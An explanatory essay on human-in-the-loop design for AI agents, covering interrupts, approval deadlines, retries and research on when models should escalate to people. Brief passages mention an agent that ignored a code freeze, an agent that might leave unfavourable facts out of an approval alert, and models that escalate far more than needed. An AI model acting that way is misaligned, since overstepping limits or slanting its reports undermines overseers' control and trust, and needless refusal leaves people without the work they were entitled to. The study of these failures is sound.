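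Restarting a step can also attach an answer to the wrong question. When a step contains several interrupts, LangGraph matches answers to questions by order. Suppose a step asks "Has the machine come back?" only if the warehouse has no record of a return, and then asks "Refund €360?" The manager answers yes to the first question, but by then the warehouse has recorded the return. When the step restarts, it skips the first question, and LangGraph applies her "yes" to the second. The agent then refunds €360 without anyone's approval. Asking only one question per step avoids this.

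### How Temporal differs

Temporal is a workflow engine, software that keeps long business processes running through crashes and restarts. LangGraph reloads a saved state, whereas Temporal keeps a history of events and replays the program against it. Operations with outside effects, such as payments, go in separate units that Temporal calls activities. During a replay, Temporal uses the recorded results of completed activities instead of running them again, until the program gets back to the line where it was waiting. The rest of the program therefore has to make the same choices each time (Vanlightly, 2025). It can't, for example, read the current time directly, because the time would be different during the replay. An activity can still run twice if a server crashes before Temporal records the result, so payments need a unique key here too.

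Temporal also has built-in timers that survive restarts, which makes deadlines easier to enforce. Its history can hold up to 51,200 events. An approval with reminders uses about 40 to 80, according to Phillip's guide on Temporal's website, *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*. At roughly eight events per tool call, an agent that makes thousands of calls could reach the limit unless it periodically starts a new history. Developers can also combine the two systems with Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, which applies Temporal's time limits and retries to LangGraph's steps.

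### When nobody answers

An interrupt in LangGraph waits indefinitely. If the manager is on holiday, Ana's refund stays unpaid until somebody notices. Enforcing a deadline requires a separate program that looks for overdue runs. Vadim's *Durable Execution in LangGraph* describes one that regularly searches a list of waiting runs and resumes up to 25 due runs each time, one after another. The shop could use such a program to resume Ana's run with the answer "no reply", and the graph could then send the question to somebody else.

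The shop has to decide in advance what happens after a missed deadline. It can keep waiting, send a reminder, ask another person, choose a safe default or abort the run. In Phillip's guide, the program sends up to three reminders, then asks a backup approver if the deadline passes. If the backup doesn't answer in the same amount of time, the program rejects the request and records the timeout.

The guide's default settings would work badly for the shop. The deadline and the interval between reminders are both 24 hours, so the first reminder is due when the deadline expires. A request sent at 6 p.m. on Friday would go to the backup on Saturday evening and be rejected on Sunday evening, before either person was back at work. Deadlines for people should count only working hours, and the first reminder should leave them enough time to respond before the deadline.

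The right default depends on how much harm waiting does. For Ana, the agent should hold the money and tell her the decision is taking longer than expected. Telling her the shop has refused would be wrong, because nobody has made that decision. Paying automatically would make the limit pointless whenever the manager was busy. But if an agent finds a faulty program charging customers twice, waiting makes things worse. The shop could let the agent pause new charges without asking, since people can easily restart them.

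Aborting is best when the task has no value after the deadline. By default, the sample agent in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* waits five minutes, then gives up without carrying out the action. Five minutes is convenient for a demonstration but far too short for a manager who is in a meeting.

### What can change while a run waits

An approval can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. While Ana's request waits over the weekend, a colleague might refund her by hand, or she might decide to keep the machine. LangChain recommends rechecking information from outside the run after a long pause, before taking the action. The `pay` step should look up how much the shop still owes Ana. If the amount has changed, the step should send the request back to the manager instead of paying a new amount under the old approval. The key doesn't help with a colleague's manual refund, which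 wouldn't carry it.

Answers also have to match the question that is currently open. If Ana changes her request and the agent asks again, a late "yes" to the first email shouldn't approve the second. Temporal's sample agent gives every request an ID and ignores any answer whose ID doesn't match the open request.

Some companies record approvals in a separate finance system. In that case, the message that resumes the run shows only that somebody has responded, so the agent has to check the finance system for the decision. If the decision is still pending, LangChain advises pausing the run again without submitting a second approval request.

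While one branch of a LangGraph run waits for an answer, other branches can finish only their current step. Suppose one branch asks the manager about the payment while another looks up the courier's damage report. The lookup can finish, and LangGraph saves the result so the lookup doesn't need to run again. But LangGraph starts the next round only when every node in the current one has finished, so the step after the lookup has to wait for the manager's answer. If two branches ask questions at the same time, each question has an ID that links it to its answer.

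Work that has to continue independently can go in a separate run. A sample agent from DBOS, a company that sells software for resumable programs, works this way. It emails an administrator about expensive refunds, and the customer can keep chatting in the meantime. The shop must still keep anything that depends on the decision out of the run that continues. Otherwise Ana might read that her money is on its way before the manager has seen the request.

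### What the manager needs to see

One of LangChain's code samples asks "Approve this action?" and gives the details as "Transfer $500". This is enough to demonstrate the code, but a manager who received it wouldn't know who was getting the money or why. LangChain's support agent does better by showing the reviewer the original email, the draft reply, the category and the urgency. A useful alert for Ana's refund might read:

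> Refund €400 to Ana Costa for order 8841? She says the coffee machine arrived broken and has sent a photo. The warehouse has no record of a return. You are getting this because the refund is above €100. Once paid, it can't be reversed. You can approve, refuse or enter another amount. If you don't answer by 3 p.m. tomorrow, Ben will get this request and Ana will hear that there is a delay.

The alert should link to Ana's email, the photo and the order, because the agent's summary may contain the very mistake the manager needs to catch. The missing return is the most important fact here because it counts against paying. An agent that has already decided to pay might leave it out, so ordinary software should fetch the return record and add it to every alert.

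The amount and recipient should also come from the saved payment request, not from text the model writes for the alert. Otherwise, the manager could read "€40" and approve a payment of €400.

### Which failures need a person

Many failures don't need anybody's attention. Shin (2026), in *LangGraph Error Handling Patterns in Production*, distinguishes four kinds, as LangChain does. They apply to the refund agent like this:

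| Failure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault | The payment service doesn't respond | Retry with the same key |
| Mistake the model can correct | The agent enters a date in the wrong format | Show the model the error and let it try again |
| Missing information | Ana has two orders and doesn't say which one she means | Pause and ask |
| Unexpected fault | A bug in the shop's code | Stop the run and alert a developer |

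The agent should also ask a person about any payment above the limit, even when nothing has failed. The right limit depends on how harmful errors and interruptions are.

Retries can prevent many unnecessary alerts. If the payment service fails on 10% of calls and the shop makes 200 payments a day, alerting somebody after every failure produces 20 alerts a day. With three attempts per payment and independent failures, all three fail only once in a thousand payments, or about once every five days. But failures during an outage are not independent. Every run would use up its retries and raise its own alert, so the shop should combine these alerts into one.

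The delay between attempts should grow each time and include a random amount, as AWS recommends, so that hundreds of runs don't all contact a recovering service at once. AWS also recommends limiting the number of retries, and not retrying after rejected logins, invalid inputs or missing permissions, because the same call will fail again. A rejected login usually needs an administrator, but the model may be able to correct an invalid input itself.

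By default, LangGraph retries errors from common web libraries only when they are server errors (HTTP 5xx). It doesn't retry HTTP 429, the usual response to too many requests, unless developers add that case. When the retries run out, an error handler can send the run to a step that asks a person. A pause doesn't count as a failure and doesn't use up any retries.

Developers should be more careful about retrying a model's judgement. If a model that checks payments for fraud flags Ana's request, that first warning should go to a person. Running the model again until it approves would defeat its purpose, because it could eventually approve by luck, just as a faulty program at StrongDM could eventually pass its scenarios.

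## Weighing the cost of an error against the cost of asking

The refund shop's €100 limit is a guess at when a refund is worth a manager's attention. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a rule that can replace this guess and test how closely language models follow it.

### The threshold

Suppose asking a person costs c_l, a wrong action costs c_w, and a right action costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while asking always costs c_l. The agent should therefore ask when c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to

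p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The escalation threshold is the confidence below which an agent should ask a person. It equals 1 minus the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. If asking costs €5 and a wrong refund loses €20, the threshold is 1 − 5/20 = 75%. If a wrong refund loses €1,000, the threshold is 99.5%. An agent that is 90% sure a refund is correct should therefore issue it if it is for €20, but ask first if it is for €1,000.

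The shop's limit is a special case of this rule. If the agent gets 95% of refunds right but cannot tell which ones it gets wrong, acting costs more than €5 on average once the refund is above €100. An agent that can tell clear cases from doubtful ones should instead pay a €300 refund when it is 99% sure, because the expected loss is €3, and ask about a €50 refund when it is 80% sure, because the expected loss is €10.

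The same formula gives an upper limit on how much asking can save. An agent that knew exactly which of its decisions were wrong would still incur the asking cost c_l for each wrong decision, so it could save at most 1 − c_l/c_w of the cost of its errors. This limit is 75% when an error costs four times as much as asking, and zero when they cost the same.

Chow had already shown that a fixed threshold is the best way to use a reject option, and the idea also comes from Charles Elkan's 2001 work on unequal error costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju apply the idea to agents that must estimate p themselves.

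### Why biased confidence costs money

Suppose the agent always overestimates p by μ. It then asks only when p + μ is below the threshold, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold by μ. With a threshold of 75% and a bias of 10 points, it acts on every case above 65%. At 65%, acting costs €7 and asking costs €5, so the agent wastes €2 by acting. The waste falls to zero at 75% and averages about €1 over the cases in between.

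Doubling the bias to 20 points quadruples the total waste if cases are evenly spread, because the average waste per case doubles to €2 and twice as many cases fall in the gap. Under these assumptions, underconfidence of the same size wastes the same amount through unnecessary questions.

When the stakes are high, an agent's confidence estimates have much less room for bias. If the threshold for acting is 99.5%, an agent that overestimates its chance of being right by 10 points will act when that chance is only 90%, risking an average loss of €100 to save the €5 cost of asking. If it instead underestimates that chance by one point, it can never report more than 99%, so it asks every time.

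### Testing eight models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether crowd-workers had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user had rated higher. All four datasets record what people did. A fifth dataset, in the appendix, covers moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save.

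Each test was a two-turn conversation. In the first turn of the loan task, the model might read that an applicant with a credit score of 712 wanted $12,000 to consolidate debts. It then predicted the lender's decision and gave a one-sentence reason. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

Most prompts also included an accuracy signal, such as a sentence stating that lenders approved 91% of applicants with scores above 700. The figures came from a decision tree, which sorts cases by their features. The signal let the researchers see how cautious a model was at a known level of accuracy. When they left it out, the model had to estimate its own accuracy.

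Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but some escalated far more than others. To compare them, the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and called the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% the model's implicit threshold. The last column below shows how costly an error would have to be for that threshold to make sense, calculated by applying the cost rule in reverse.

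| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, if asking costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |

A threshold can exceed 100% because it comes from a fitted straight line. It means the model escalated so often that the line was still above 50% at perfect accuracy.

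These prompts didn't mention costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself, but nobody chose them. A shop that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano to save money could find its agent asking about most refunds instead of paying them, even though its instructions hadn't changed. Model size doesn't reliably predict caution, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one and the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious.

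A single implicit threshold doesn't show how a model's escalation rate changes with accuracy. Several models' rates went up and down as accuracy rose. A model whose rate drifts from 60% to 40% can also have the same threshold as one that switches abruptly from always asking to never asking, though only the abrupt switch follows the rule.

On the moral dilemmas, the models escalated 68% to 100% of the time, and the signal made little difference for most of them. That seems sensible for questions with no agreed answer.

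### How accurate models think they are

The researchers estimated a model's confidence in itself by comparing how often it escalated with and without the signal. If a model escalated 30% of cases without a signal, and the same share when the signal gave an accuracy of 85%, they inferred that it believed it was 85% accurate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

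GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 on toxic comments. A developer can correct a constant bias by moving the threshold, but no single threshold corrects errors in both directions. A model's confidence also had little relation to how often it escalated. Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident model on average, yet it escalated more than almost any other.

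The method is indirect, and a model might escalate less without a signal only because nothing in the prompt draws its attention to uncertainty. But models were also overconfident when researchers asked them for a probability. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models review finished attempts at 100 programming tasks and estimate the chance that each had succeeded. Each model reviewed attempts by an agent running on that same model. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, while 35% of the attempts had succeeded. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

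### Telling a model what errors cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move the thresholds. They told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. A decision counted as correct if the model escalated when accuracy for that kind of case was below that threshold, or acted when it was above. They also tried having the models reason more before answering.

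| Change to the baseline | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The baseline scores are low partly because those prompts didn't give the cost ratio, so the models couldn't have known the right threshold. The more worrying result is that stating the costs hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B until it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate, but it also escalated less, so its decisions about when to ask were no better. Even with both changes, GPT-5-mini got about one decision in eight wrong, although it only had to compare the accuracy in the prompt with 75%. (GPT-5-mini skipped the film task because of a content filter, so the two columns don't cover quite the same cases.)

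Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of asking. These examples covered three of the datasets and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model made the right decision in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the film data, which it had not seen in training.

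When the researchers removed the signal, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still followed the procedure and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. So the training had taught it to apply the rule, but not to judge how likely it was to be right.

Even 84% overstates how well the model decides when to ask. If the model always assumes an accuracy of about 80%, it will act when an error is twice as bad as asking and escalate when an error is at least eight times as bad, regardless of the case. Both choices are often right. When an error is four times as bad, the model should act only if its accuracy is above 75%, so the estimate matters. The model scored only 48% to 68% at that ratio.

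### Where an accuracy figure could come from

A refund agent isn't told how often it gets a given kind of request right. The obvious substitute is its own stated confidence, corrected using past results. If an agent reports 73% confidence but succeeds 35% of the time, a developer can treat a stated 73% as 35%. Kaddour and colleagues made this kind of correction for GPT-5.2-Codex and cut its average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01.

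This kind of correction only fixes the average. An agent that estimates a 35% chance of success for every task is perfectly calibrated if it succeeds at 35% of them, but it would ask about either all of them or none. The agent also has to give higher estimates to its successes than to its failures. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.58, and the correction can't raise that score because it doesn't change the order of the estimates.

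*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence exceeded their success rate, but it is a little more optimistic because it considers the confidence scores useful for ranking. It suggests that a model tends to justify an action it has already committed to.

Prompting a reviewing model to look for bugs can counteract this. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' cases, a patch that ultimately failed added a missing identifier to the data that a library website fetched. A model prompted to judge whether the patch was correct gave it an 85% chance. A model prompted to find problems found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance. Across all the tasks, the bug-finding prompt raised Claude's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 but didn't help GPT-5.2-Codex. With only 100 tasks,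 the differences could be due to chance, and each review cost about twice as much.

Another option is to train a separate program to predict when the model is wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested this for content moderation. Its predictor combines the model's probabilities for the possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it reported that the evidence or the moderation policy was unclear. When GPT-4o mini moderated text, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single signal, and sent 148 items to people instead of 331. On videos, the gains were smaller, and for some models the predictor did no better than a single signal.

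They estimate that a review costs 64% as much as an error, so even a perfect predictor could save at most 36% of the cost of errors. Yet they report a combined cost of $38 for the 148 reviews and the missed errors, compared with $127 if nobody reviews anything. At their own prices, the reviews alone would cost about $80. Their formula includes only the cost of missed errors but also subtracts a credit for caught ones, which counts the benefit of each caught error twice. Without that credit, the total is roughly $120, so the predictor is clearly better than the simple signals but barely better than never asking.

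### When the person is wrong or busy

In the loan data, the right answer is whatever the lender decided, so escalating to the lender always gives the right answer. A shop manager can make mistakes. If she is right with probability q, asking costs c_l plus an average of (1 − q) × c_w for her errors, and the agent should ask only when

p < q − c_l/c_w.

If she is right 95% of the time, the threshold for a €20 error falls from 75% to 70%, and the threshold for a €1,000 error falls from 99.5% to 94.5%. There is no point in asking somebody less likely to be right than the agent, however expensive the error. The value of q must also be estimated from the kind of case that the agent refers to her. If those are mostly hard cases, her overall record will overstate q.

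Research on learning to defer studies this tradeoff directly. Selective prediction, the older field, studies when a model should decline to answer. In learning to defer, a particular expert handles the declined cases. Early papers by David Madras and colleagues (2018) and by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) train the model and the handover rule together, so the rule can reflect the expert's strengths as well as the model's weaknesses.

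This reasoning assumes that the agent asks a person in order to be more accurate, but sometimes it needs permission. Even if Jason Lemkin's agent had been 99.9% sure that its command was harmless, it should have obeyed the freeze, because the decision wasn't the agent's to make.

The other assumption is that the person answers immediately. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed cost of asking with one that grows with the queue of unanswered questions. Suppose each waiting refund costs the shop €1 an hour because customers get annoyed, and the manager answers one request an hour. If nine requests are already waiting, a tenth adds about €10 in waiting costs, so asking costs €15 instead of €5. The threshold for a €20 error drops from 75% to 25%, while the threshold for a €1,000 error only drops from 99.5% to 98.5%. As the manager's queue grows,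 the agent should therefore stop asking about small refunds long before it stops asking about large ones.

Saketos and colleagues also have a good way to estimate the missing accuracy figure, using the answers people give. Their system groups cases by confidence, for example by how many of several sampled answers agree, and records how often the model was right in each group. But it can check an answer only when it asks a person. If a few lucky results make a group look safe, the system stops asking about that group and never gets the data to correct the mistake. To avoid this, it uses a deliberately low estimate of each group's accuracy, which rises as evidence accumulates, so it asks a lot at first and less later.

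The researchers prove that if every group's accuracy is clearly above or below the threshold, the extra loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. They tested the method on mathematical and medical questions with Qwen models and found that taking the queue into account mattered a great deal when experts were slow. However, they assume that experts never make mistakes and that each question is independent of the others.

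### Asking partway through a run

An agent on a long task has to decide at every step whether to continue or ask, and the cost rule leaves out the benefit of gathering more information first. Suppose the refund agent is 60% sure that it should pay Ana €20. Asking costs €5, and paying costs €8 on average. But for €0.10 it can check the courier's tracking record, which is equally likely to leave it 95% sure or 25% sure. If it is 95% sure, it pays, at an expected cost of €1. Otherwise it asks, for €5. The average cost is €3.10 including the check, which is less than paying or asking now. The agent's confidence is still 60% on average, but the check helps it make a better choice between paying and asking.

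Problems like this are called optimal stopping problems, and they go back to Abraham Wald's work on sequential tests in the 1940s. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies the idea to a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one. After each step, the small model updates its estimate of the chance that its finished answer will be right. It then either takes another step, which carries a small penalty, or hands over the task.

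The calculation starts at the last step, where nothing more can be learned, so the threshold is q − c_l/c_w, with q now the stronger model's accuracy. One step earlier, the small model compares the cost of handing over with the cost of one more step plus the expected cost of the best choice after that. Repeating this comparison back to the first step gives a threshold for every step.

In Shaikh's simulation, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, handing over to a stronger model that is right 90% of the time carries 0.15, and each of 40 steps carries 0.002. At the final step, the small model therefore hands over if its chance of being right is below 75%. Before that, the threshold is only 2% to 8%, because another step adds little penalty and gives more evidence about whether the small model will succeed. This policy got 96.0% of answers right and handed over 40% of tasks. A short-sighted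 rule that ignores the value of waiting got 93.4% right and handed over 68%. Its threshold started at 83%, well above the small model's initial 60% chance of being right, so it gave up on most tasks after one step. A single threshold, tuned in advance and used at every step, got 95.8% right with the same total penalty as the full policy. In this simulation, nearly all the benefit came from waiting for some evidence rather than from the full calculation.

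Shaikh's main theoretical result is a regret bound, a limit on how much a wrong estimate can cost compared with a perfect one. A wrong estimate only matters if the threshold lies between it and the true probability, so the true probability is never further from the threshold than from the estimate. Each percentage point between the true probability and the threshold costs one percent of c_w, so the average regret is at most c_w times the average error in the estimate. For example, if the threshold is 75%, the true probability is 70% and the agent's estimate is 80%, the agent acts when it should ask. If an error costs €20, acting costs €1 more on average than asking, which is within the bound of €2.

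Shaikh concludes that developers should improve an agent's confidence estimates before they refine its rule for asking. The simulation supports this. When 30% of the failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the small model asked for help less often even though it needed more. The bound is weaker support than it seems, because it covers one decision at a time and holds in this simple form only at the short-sighted threshold, which did badly in the simulation. Any other threshold adds an extra term, which can be much larger. Shaikh originally claimed the bound for every threshold but withdrew the claim after finding a counterexample.

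In a test with real models, a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters attempted 257 short programming tasks and could hand them to a version with 7 billion. On their own, the small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. The system estimated the small model's chance of success from the probabilities of the tokens it was writing, and handed the task over when the estimate fell below 50%. It handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and 74.7% of all tasks were solved. Handing over the same share at random would have solved about 69%.

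The system generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model working alone, because it abandoned bad attempts early. Tokens from the large model cost more to produce, though, so any saving in money would be smaller. The test also used one fixed threshold, so it didn't try out the optimal stopping calculation. The large model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, or 56%, well below its 80.9% overall. Similarly, a shop that measured its manager's accuracy on all refunds could overestimate how much she would help with the hard ones.

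### How early confidence becomes useful

Stopping early only makes sense if the agent's early confidence predicts whether it will succeed. In Shaikh's coding test, the AUROC of the estimate rose from 0.51 at the start to 0.76 at the end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a sharper rise when five models searched the web to answer difficult questions. Halfway through, no measure of confidence had an average AUROC above 0.60, but the models' stated confidence reached 0.85 at the end.

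This is probably because the agents kept changing direction. On one of the benchmarks, 87% of runs contained at least one clear change of approach, with an average of 8.5 per run. Low confidence in a search that the agent is about to abandon is a poor predictor of whether the final answer will be right. Confidence was a better predictor on command-line tasks, where the halfway score was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Commands change files, so an agent can't switch approach as freely, and early trouble is more likely to last.

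Kaddour and colleagues found that an agent's doubts during a coding run can be almost useless for predicting whether the run will fail. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. A rule to ask for help whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted nearly every run.

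Training may make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen model to state at every step how likely the whole run was to succeed. The reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is highest when the model states its true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, saying 30% gives an average reward of 0.79, while saying 90% gives 0.43. In the ALFWorld house game, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without hurting the agent's success rate.

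The trained agent had mostly learned to recognise hard tasks. It could tell from the first step which games it would probably lose, but it was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same game. Recognising a hard task lets an agent hand it to a person before doing any work, but it helps less with noticing that a run has gone wrong. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) reports better calibration across eight benchmarks from a simple model that uses features of the entire run, but much of that information is only available at the end.

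Li and colleagues recommend letting a research agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. With the same number of steps, this gave more accurate answers than making the agent stop and reconsider partway through. It works because searching the web changes nothing, so a failed run wastes only time and computing power. A refund agent can't wait until it finishes to check, because by then it has paid. But it can read the email, look up the order, check the tracking record, prepare the payment and do everything else before it pays. At that point it has all the evidence it will get, and a question can still prevent a mistaken refund.

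## Asking when an instruction is unclear

A refund agent can check the courier's website to see whether a parcel came back, but it can't look up which of two orders a customer meant. When an agent doesn't know what somebody wants, it often has to guess or ask.

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) studied this choice in robots that follow written instructions. Suppose somebody tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on it. In their method, KnowNo, a language model reads the instruction and a list of the objects, then writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring the sentences directly would work badly, because longer sentences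 tend to get lower probabilities.

The scores may still be too high or too low. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to choose a cut-off. The robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off, acts if exactly one remains, and otherwise asks a person.

### How KnowNo sets the cut-off

Suppose the user wants the right action to be among the remaining options at least 80% of the time. She has nine practice scenarios in which a person has marked the right action. The model scored those actions 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10.

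Conformal prediction subtracts each score from 1, so a high number means the model did badly. This gives 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. With N practice scenarios and an allowed failure rate of ε, the method takes the number in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the smallest. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth number is 0.70. The cut-off is therefore 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

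If the plastic bowl scores 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.35, both options stay above the cut-off and the robot asks which one to use. If the instruction mentions the plastic bowl and that option scores 0.92, the robot goes ahead without asking. A user who wants 90% instead of 80% has to use the ninth number, which lowers the cut-off to 0.10. More options then remain, so the robot asks more often.

This works because, if a tenth scenario comes from the same source as the other nine, the score of its right action is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. KnowNo drops the right action only if its score is below 0.30, which would make it the lowest or second lowest of the ten, so the chance of dropping it is two in ten.

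### What the guarantee covers

If the person always chooses correctly, the robot's plan can be wrong only when the right action is missing from the remaining options. KnowNo therefore guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − ε, even if the model's scores are poor, but a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the options labelled D and E regardless of their content, the plans still met the 85% target, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

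The guarantee assumes that new scenarios resemble the practice ones, that the text describes the relevant objects, and that the robot can physically carry out its plan. A small practice set can also be unrepresentative, so the researchers adjusted the cut-off to make the guarantee hold for 99% of the practice sets they might have drawn. Labelling the 400 scenarios they used took one and a half to four hours.

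The guarantee is also only an average. If half of the instructions are ambiguous, a robot could reach 85% by getting all the clear ones right and only 70% of the ambiguous ones. KnowNo also counts a fire in the microwave and coffee in the wrong mug as one failure each, whereas the cost threshold depends on how much harm an error does.

Tasks with several steps need a different calibration, because errors compound and each action changes what the robot sees next. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one practice scenario and records the lowest score that the right action received at any step. For scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, it records 0.4. The robot uses the resulting cut-off at every step. If a task's lowest score reaches the cut-off, the right action's score reaches it at every step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. This method usually leads to a lower cut-off and more questions.

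### How well KnowNo worked

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to a simulated person's tastes, but the model was given only some of those tastes. The robot completed 74% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%. When it couldn't ask for help, it completed 38%. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method with uncalibrated scores completed 72% of trials but asked for help at 72% of steps.

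In an office kitchen, another robot had the right plan 87% of the time, above its 85% target, but completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. The researchers made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so these 2023 results don't show how often a robot would need help in ordinary use.

Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, repeated the kitchen experiment in text with GPT-3.5 and got similar results, with 79% success and an 80% help rate. They then wrote 1,000 pairs of harder tasks. In one pair, the robot is told to pour coffee into either "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug", and a glass mug is also available. KnowNo and two related methods typically asked for help on almost every task or almost none, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. Having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" usually worked better. The newest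 models in the study were GPT-4 and Llama 3, so newer models may do better.

Conformal prediction guarantees that the right action will usually be among the remaining options, but even a clear instruction can leave more than one. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the model to leave fewer options and reports that its robots ask for help less often.

### Software tasks with details removed

KnowNo needs a short list of possible actions, which a coding agent doesn't have. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 500 real reports of software problems that people had already judged clear enough to work from. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing details such as error messages and code samples. The agents worked from the full report, the short one, or the short one with a simulated user who could answer questions. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, had the full report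 and the locations of the files to change, and it told the agent when it didn't have an answer.

When the prompt required the agents to ask questions, every model solved more problems than it did with the short report alone, by as much as 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many as it did with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many. Asking also lengthened Sonnet 4's average run from 65 steps to 75.

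The models did much worse when they had to decide whether to ask. The researchers gave them a random mix of full and short reports and tried three prompts. The table shows how often each model asked with the prompt that described questions as critical to success.

| Model | Asked about short reports | Asked about full reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 90% | 36% |
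| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 34% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% |

Only the two Sonnet models were good at telling the short reports from the others. Llama asked about nearly all the reports, and Qwen never asked. Prompts had unpredictable effects. Deepseek-v2 asked questions about 69% of the short reports when the prompt allowed questions, but only 6% when the prompt strongly encouraged them.

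The short reports were obviously vague, which made this version of the problem easier. Real reports that leave something out usually contain more technical detail, so the gap may be harder to notice.

### Gaps that appear partway through

Sometimes an instruction seems complete until the agent starts work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, presents 300 tasks built around this problem, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Scale AI provides data and tests for AI models. Each task has three to five gaps, and an agent has to resolve all of them to pass. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't say how quick a stop has to be.

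The researchers confirmed that agents had to explore to find the gaps. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

The benchmark measures recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about. An agent could raise its recall by asking about everything, so the benchmark also measures precision, the share of questions that address a real gap. The combined score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each address a different gap, its recall is 80%, its precision is 8%, and its combined score is 14.5%.

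These are the results for database tasks, where a pass means at least one success in three attempts:

| Model | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

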